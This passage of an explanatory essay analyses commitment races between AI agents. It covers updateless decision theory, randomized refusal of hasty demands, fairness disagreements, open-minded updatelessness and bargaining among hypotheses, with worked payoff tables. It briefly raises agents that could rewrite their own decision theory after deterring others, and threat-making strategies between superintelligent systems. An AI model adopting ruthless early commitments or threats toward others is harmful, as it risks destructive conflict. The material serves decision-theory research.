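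The case for acting early also applies to rules about commitment. *Boomerang* suggests introducing the protocol before anyone knows who will be best at making ruthless commitments, because whoever gains that advantage will oppose the protocol.

Early deals differ from the early demands that cause commitment races, because each side knows and agrees to the same terms. A deferral rule could therefore delay one-sided demands while allowing agreements that everyone affected has signed. Getting everyone affected to sign would be difficult for the largest deals, since an agreement between the United States and China to divide future resources would affect every other country.

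## Updateless policies that reward waiting

A delay rule works only while agents use the system that imposes it. Another way to slow the race is to change how agents respond to hasty demands. If counterparts won't yield to a demand that someone locked in early, agents gain little by rushing. But yielding to an irrevocable demand is usually better for an agent than fighting it, so the agent needs some way to keep refusing, which an updateless policy could provide.

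### Paying after losing a coin toss

In a standard thought experiment, a stranger who reliably predicts A's choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the stranger asks A for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands tails, the stranger gives A $1,000, but only if A would have paid on heads.

Once A sees heads, paying only loses $100. Before the toss, though, a plan to pay is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450 on average, while a plan to refuse is worth nothing. An agent that always acts on its latest beliefs would like to bind itself to paying before the toss, but if it had no chance to, it refuses once it sees heads. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it follows the plan that looked best before the toss.

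The coin could also be a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. A could calculate the answer and would then have the same reason to refuse. This version matters for bargaining because agents can learn about each other by thinking as well as by watching.

An agent can be updateless about some facts and not others. If it might learn three facts, it has eight choices about which to disregard. *The Commitment Races problem* compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and predicts that agents will have strong reasons to do it as soon as possible.

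### Taking away the reward for haste

In the commit-or-wait model, seeing that B has already demanded 90 of the 100 units is like seeing heads. If each agent loses 50 units in a conflict, A gets 10 by accepting and loses 50 by refusing. A refuses only to benefit in the other case, in which B expects a refusal and therefore waits, and each agent gets 50.

If A always waits, it can deter early demands without refusing all of them. In this illustrative model, where k is the extra loss from conflict, B gains nothing by committing to a demand of d if A refuses with a probability r that satisfies

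r ≥ (d − 50) / (d + k).

Some counterparts will commit whatever A's policy is. Against them, refusing costs A an average of r(k + 100 − d) compared with always accepting. But if A always accepted, every counterpart would have a reason to commit, so A gains d − 50 from each one that its policy persuades to wait. The policy is therefore worthwhile as long as the share of counterparts that commit anyway is below

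(d + k) / (100 + 2k).

| Demand (d) | Extra conflict loss (k) | Refusals needed | A's average loss if B commits anyway | Highest share of such counterparts A can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 17% | 7 | 60% |
| 60 | 50 | 9% | 8 | 55% |
| 90 | 0 | 44% | 4 | 90% |
| 90 | 50 | 29% | 17 | 70% |

Some counterparts that commit anyway have never heard of A's policy. In the last row, the policy benefits A only if at least 30% of counterparts learn about it in time and respond. A has a reason to refuse even the counterparts that didn't know, though refusing them seems pointless. If A made an exception for them, B could get its way by committing before it found out.

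A also has to know how much B would lose in a conflict. If A assumes that B would lose an extra 50 units and refuses 29% of demands for 90, but B would actually lose nothing extra, B expects about 64 units and commits. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) recommends always refusing a threat from someone whose payoffs are completely unknown. That would deter B in either case, but A would lose 60 units instead of 17 whenever a counterpart committed anyway. A would benefit from the policy only if fewer than 40% of counterparts did so.

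A refusal also has to be final. In a discussion of Samin's proposal, one commenter imagined claiming $9 out of $10 from an agent that accepts about half the time, then offering an even split whenever it refuses. The claimant would get about $7 on average. Rejecting all second offers prevents this, but it also rules out deals with someone who has an honest reason to return, such as discovering that their alternative was worse than they thought. The problem doesn't arise with irrevocable demands, because the claimant can't make a second offer.

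### Disagreeing about what is fair

The model treats an equal split as the obvious result of waiting. In practice, the agents may disagree about what they would have agreed to, so A may punish a counterpart that was trying to be fair.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) considers two agents that play the Prisoner's Dilemma four times and can read each other's code. Each gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose B will cooperate in only three rounds, and only if A cooperates in all four. A would then get 9 points and B would get 14. This is slightly better for A than the 8 points from mutual defection, but Yudkowsky thinks A should refuse, because otherwise every agent that can read its code will offer it the same deal.

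Now suppose B sincerely believes that 11 for A and 13 for B would be fair. If A accepts that split, other agents have a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favor themselves. But A can safely accept a deal that gives A 10 and B 11. B gets less than the 12 it would have had under A's idea of fairness, so B gains nothing by holding a different idea, and both still get more than 8. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept less than a fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share.

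Refusing at random applies the same principle. The discussion of Samin's proposal quotes a later example from Yudkowsky, in which two people divide 12 sweets. If one claims 7, the other accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7, so the claimant gets slightly less than 6 on average. This is the formula above with no extra loss from conflict.

The original rule wastes less when it is practical. Suppose A thinks 50/50 is fair and B thinks it deserves 60. If A refuses one time in six, B averages 50 and A averages 33. If they instead look for a deal that each considers slightly worse than fair for the other, they could settle on just under 50 for B and just under 40 for A, wasting about 10 units every time instead of all 100 one time in six. Kokotajlo's two systems, which defined bullying differently, could have used the same rule. In the earlier example, A would have got just under 50 and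 B just under 33, with about 17 units wasted and no war.

To find such a deal, the agents have to communicate, be able to settle for something less valuable than the whole pie, and have a reason to be generous to each other. A commenter suggested that each side should receive whatever the other considers its fair share. This wastes as little as possible, but A decides only B's payoff, so A loses nothing by declaring that B deserves almost nothing. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by also reducing A's payoff when A claims more for itself.

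*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalizes the idea to any number of players by giving each a "fair set", the outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. Yudkowsky left open how an agent should decide what is fair. The rule limits the damage from disagreement if both sides adopt it before adopting something harsher.

### The policy is itself an early commitment

A's refusals can deter B only if B learns about them before locking in a demand. A therefore wants to adopt its policy, and make it known, as early as possible. But B could, just as early, adopt a policy of demanding 90 whatever A does.

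Suppose both do this without knowing about each other, and conflict reduces payoffs by an extra 50 units. They then conflict 29% of the time. B averages 50, the same as if it had waited, while A averages −7. At this rate, A's policy removes the reward for haste without punishing it. A could make B's haste clearly unprofitable by refusing more often, but it would then lose even more against a B that had already committed.

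A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk made a similar point in response to Samin. A threatener and their target each have to decide whether to let their strategy depend on the other's. Whatever the other's strategy, the target wants to refuse so that the threatener will hold back, and the threatener wants to threaten so that the target will give in. Cooperation among potential targets to resist threats may favor the target, but the commenter pointed out that other factors could favor the threatener.

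Updateless agents have an advantage over ordinary agents but not over each other. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) examines updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent chooses the policy with the best average result according to its original beliefs. In Chicken, a UDT agent can commit to going straight and leave an ordinary agent to adapt. But two UDT agents each want to commit first while also understanding how the other will react, which Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision."

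The agents have to choose as if writing their decisions on slips of paper without looking at each other's. The choice is also more complicated than an ordinary one. In Chicken, a driver has two possible actions, but there are four plans for responding to the other driver's action, 16 rules that assign an action to each of those plans, and 65,536 rules one level further up. Demski notes that agents in this race have to make more complicated decisions in less time and with less information.

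People usually learn what to expect from each other through experience, or by imagining how repeated encounters would go. Demski argues that agents need something similar to find a good equilibrium, but an agent that disregards what it learns can't fully benefit from it. Imagining repeated encounters also has a drawback, because under the folk theorem repeated games allow many bad equilibria as well as good ones.

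It would help if all agents chose their policies from the same original beliefs, because they could then predict each other's choices. Demski sees no reason to expect shared beliefs. Each agent could try to imagine a position of ignorance from which everyone would agree, but they might not all imagine the same one.

A mandatory delay would help with the timing problem. If B's commitment stayed tentative for a while, B could learn about A's policy and withdraw. But if A's policy had to go through the same delay, B could also use that time to bind itself outside the system.

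### Does an updateless agent have to avoid information?

In 2024, Martín Soto argued that updatelessness probably wouldn't save superintelligent systems from commitment races, because an agent that worries about being exploited through what it learns might commit before learning more.

Yudkowsky replied that a properly updateless agent should never need to avoid information. It can look at the coin, see heads and still pay. It can also see another driver going straight and still not swerve, if that was the best plan to begin with. Such an agent responds to each discovery as its past self would have wanted. The only exception Yudkowsky allowed was a perverse counterpart that accepts a loss to punish the agent for knowing something.

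Soto agreed and said that describing updateless agents as scared of information had been partly a caricature. The hard question is when an agent's actions should depend on what it learns. Soto argued that no rule can answer this for every agent, because the answer depends on the agent's initial beliefs.

Under the refusal policy, differences in agents' starting beliefs could lead to conflict. With a demand of 90 and an extra conflict loss of 50, A should follow the policy if it thinks fewer than 70% of counterparts will commit regardless. An agent that initially puts this share at 60% should therefore refuse some demands, while one that puts it at 80% should always accept. Both reason correctly from their own beliefs, but if B mistakes the first agent for the second, it will lock in its demand and may end up in a conflict. Further evidence could bring the two agents' beliefs together, but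 each would have to decide from its original beliefs whether to act on that evidence.

Yudkowsky expects commitment races only between agents that respond foolishly to apparent commitments, but has acknowledged a basic problem here that he doesn't know how to solve. Soto thought most superintelligences probably wouldn't adopt the same degree of updatelessness, or easily avoid commitment races when they meet. They disagree partly about how far intelligence alone makes different agents' starting beliefs compatible, which nobody has tested.

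Soto also asked which kind of agent would last longer. An agent that stakes everything on its early beliefs wins or loses a lot depending on whether they are right, so more cautious agents might outlast it, much as gamblers who never bet all their money outlast those who do. But agents that always adapt may lose most of their resources to those that don't.

### Making information harmless

One participant in the debate suggested designing agents that would never accept a loss to avoid learning something. Such an agent would first try to agree with its counterpart on a plan good for both. If that failed, it would respond in a way that left the counterpart slightly worse off than under the plan. The agent could then safely learn that its counterpart had committed first.

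In the original game of Chicken, for example, a coin toss to decide who swerves is worth 0 to each driver on average. Suppose A discovers that B has instead committed to going straight. If A goes straight with probability x, B expects (1 − x) − 10x = 1 − 11x. This is below 0 if x is more than 1/11, so A could go straight 10% of the time and swerve otherwise. B would then average −0.1, less than the coin toss would have given it. If B commits anyway, this policy lowers A's average from −1, the payoff from always swerving, to −1.9.

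Soto doubted that this could work for every kind of information. An agent that never regrets learning anything would never gain by binding itself, and Soto thought that only a completely updateless agent could meet that standard. Such an agent would have to rely forever on beliefs that probably left out something important. B might also respond with its own policy, such as punishing anyone whose idea of a good plan differs too much from B's. But Soto accepted that the design might work well in practice if most of what real agents learn about cooperation is safe.

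### Changing a commitment when something unforeseen comes up

An agent that binds itself early may also have failed to imagine an important possibility. Open-minded updatelessness, which Macé and colleagues proposed in 2023, lets it correct this mistake. When the agent thinks of a new possibility, it estimates the probability it should have assigned to that possibility at the outset. It then follows the plan that would have been best at the outset given that probability, as far as its past actions still allow.

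A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps its old plan. This makes it more predictable, but the old plan may not cover a situation the agent had never imagined.

In the game of Chicken, Alice sees her counterpart dare and only then thinks of "crazy" counterparts, which dare whatever she does. The table compares her two plans for this situation.

| Alice's plan if she sees her counterpart dare | Against a normal counterpart | Against a crazy counterpart | Average if the chance of a crazy one is p |
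|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

As before, swerving is the better plan if p is above 1/10, because a normal counterpart predicts Alice's plan and dares only if she would swerve.

Here p is the probability that Alice should have assigned before the game, which can be very different from what she believes after seeing her counterpart dare. Suppose p is 5%. If Alice's plan is to dare, a normal counterpart would swerve, so a counterpart that dares must be crazy. An ordinary agent would now swerve to avoid the crash. An open-minded updateless agent still dares and crashes, because planning to dare averages −0.5 and planning to swerve averages −1. It changes its plan only if crazy counterparts should have seemed common enough from the start.

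This willingness to change lets a normal counterpart exploit Alice by daring on purpose. Daring also makes her think of crazy counterparts. If the counterpart had swerved, she would never have thought of them and would have kept her original plan.

Macé and colleagues also describe a version of Alice that refuses to revise her plan whenever revising it would let a counterpart exploit her. She always dares. If p is 20%, normal counterparts swerve, but she crashes into the crazy ones and averages −2 instead of −1. This is why Macé and colleagues accept some exploitation.

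A critic objected that this only moves the race elsewhere, because an agent could do something outrageous just to make others take a new possibility seriously and give in to it. Defenders replied that an agent that had known about crazy counterparts from the start would also have planned to swerve, so an open-minded agent is no worse off than a better-informed one. This is a good defense of changing the plan, but it doesn't end the race, because a better-informed updateless agent would face it too.

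Agents may also face pressure to close their minds. Macé and colleagues note that a fixed policy may be easier for others to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment. An agent might also want to close its mind to save computing power, or because it fears coming to hold beliefs that it now rejects.

### Learning without giving up the policy

Demski later argued in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that updateless agents need to be open-minded even when they deal with nobody else. He imagines an agent that initially believes it has a 50% chance of ending up in a world run by lizards. The lizards reward agents that would have acted on their latest information if they had ended up on Earth. The agent finds itself on Earth, where there are no lizards, but it still refuses to pay when the coin lands heads because it keeps giving weight to its original belief. An agent with a wide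 range of starting beliefs could follow many strange rules for similar reasons.

In another of Demski's examples, the stranger returns every week to ask for $100 based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, A would have received $10,000 for each week it would have paid. A strictly updateless agent keeps paying forever. Demski suggests that an agent might do better to eventually take each fact into account, or to treat its competing beliefs as parties that bargain with each other.

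Bargaining can produce a compromise. Suppose A has $500 and the stranger will ask five times. A strictly updateless agent compares the averages in the table below and always pays. Now suppose the two possible versions of A, one that won the toss and one that lost, could bargain, and each would get nothing if they failed to agree. Under the Nash bargaining solution, they would choose the option with the largest product of their payoffs, which is to pay twice.

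| Number of payments | A's money if it lost the toss | A's money if it won | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | $25,250 | 0 |

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) made this idea more concrete. The agent's hypotheses bargain over its policy, and if they can't agree, the agent acts on its latest information. Demski's example is an AI that will soon learn whether people value rainbows or puppies. The two possibilities are equally likely at first, but rainbows would be worth 100 units and puppies only 90. Suppose that people also care about what the AI would have done if the answer had been different.

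If the AI always makes rainbows, it gets 100 + 100 when people value rainbows and nothing when they value puppies, for an average of 100. If it makes whatever people turn out to value, it averages 95. A strictly updateless AI therefore makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies. Demski's proposal rules this out, because the puppy hypothesis would do worse than the 90 units it is guaranteed without a deal.

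If whatever is better under one hypothesis is worse under another, no deal can benefit both. The product of the gains is then always zero, so the proposal ranks a good deal for the other hypotheses no higher than no deal at all. The proposal also resolves disagreements only within a single agent, so two agents that both use it could still start from different beliefs about each other.

In a December 2025 review of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy agreed that no agent can both learn and be perfectly updateless. Kosoy prefers an agent that is updateless about physical facts, such as how a coin landed, but learns freely about logic and mathematics. This agent would pay after seeing heads and would never have a reason to stop thinking.

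This division leaves an important gap in commitment races, because if A works out B's demand by reasoning about B's code, A has learned a logical fact, and B can expect A to adapt to it. A might avoid adapting by adopting a specific refusal policy before it starts reasoning about B, but this would be another early commitment. Soto also doubted that agents can always separate the two kinds of fact, or that they would all draw the line in the same place.

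A counterpart also needs to know that the policy will last. An agent that can edit its own code might replace its decision theory after it has deterred others. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory. Even if an agent does not want to change its decision theory, its counterpart would still have to verify which one it uses.

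### What an agent could safely learn first

Even without settling all of this, an early AI system could study bargaining in general and put off thinking about what particular counterparts might demand. This would let it choose a better policy with less risk of adapting to a hard demand it had predicted. It would still have to adopt the policy before its counterparts committed, and it might learn about them by accident.

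People could also teach it things that seem safe to know in almost any situation. Soto's example is safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). Because an SPI makes refusal less harmful to A, its policy could be worth using even if more of its counterparts committed anyway. With a demand of 90, removing the extra conflict loss of 50 raises the limit on the share who commit from 70% to 90%. But A would also have to refuse more often, and its counterparts would have to learn of the higher rate before making their demands.
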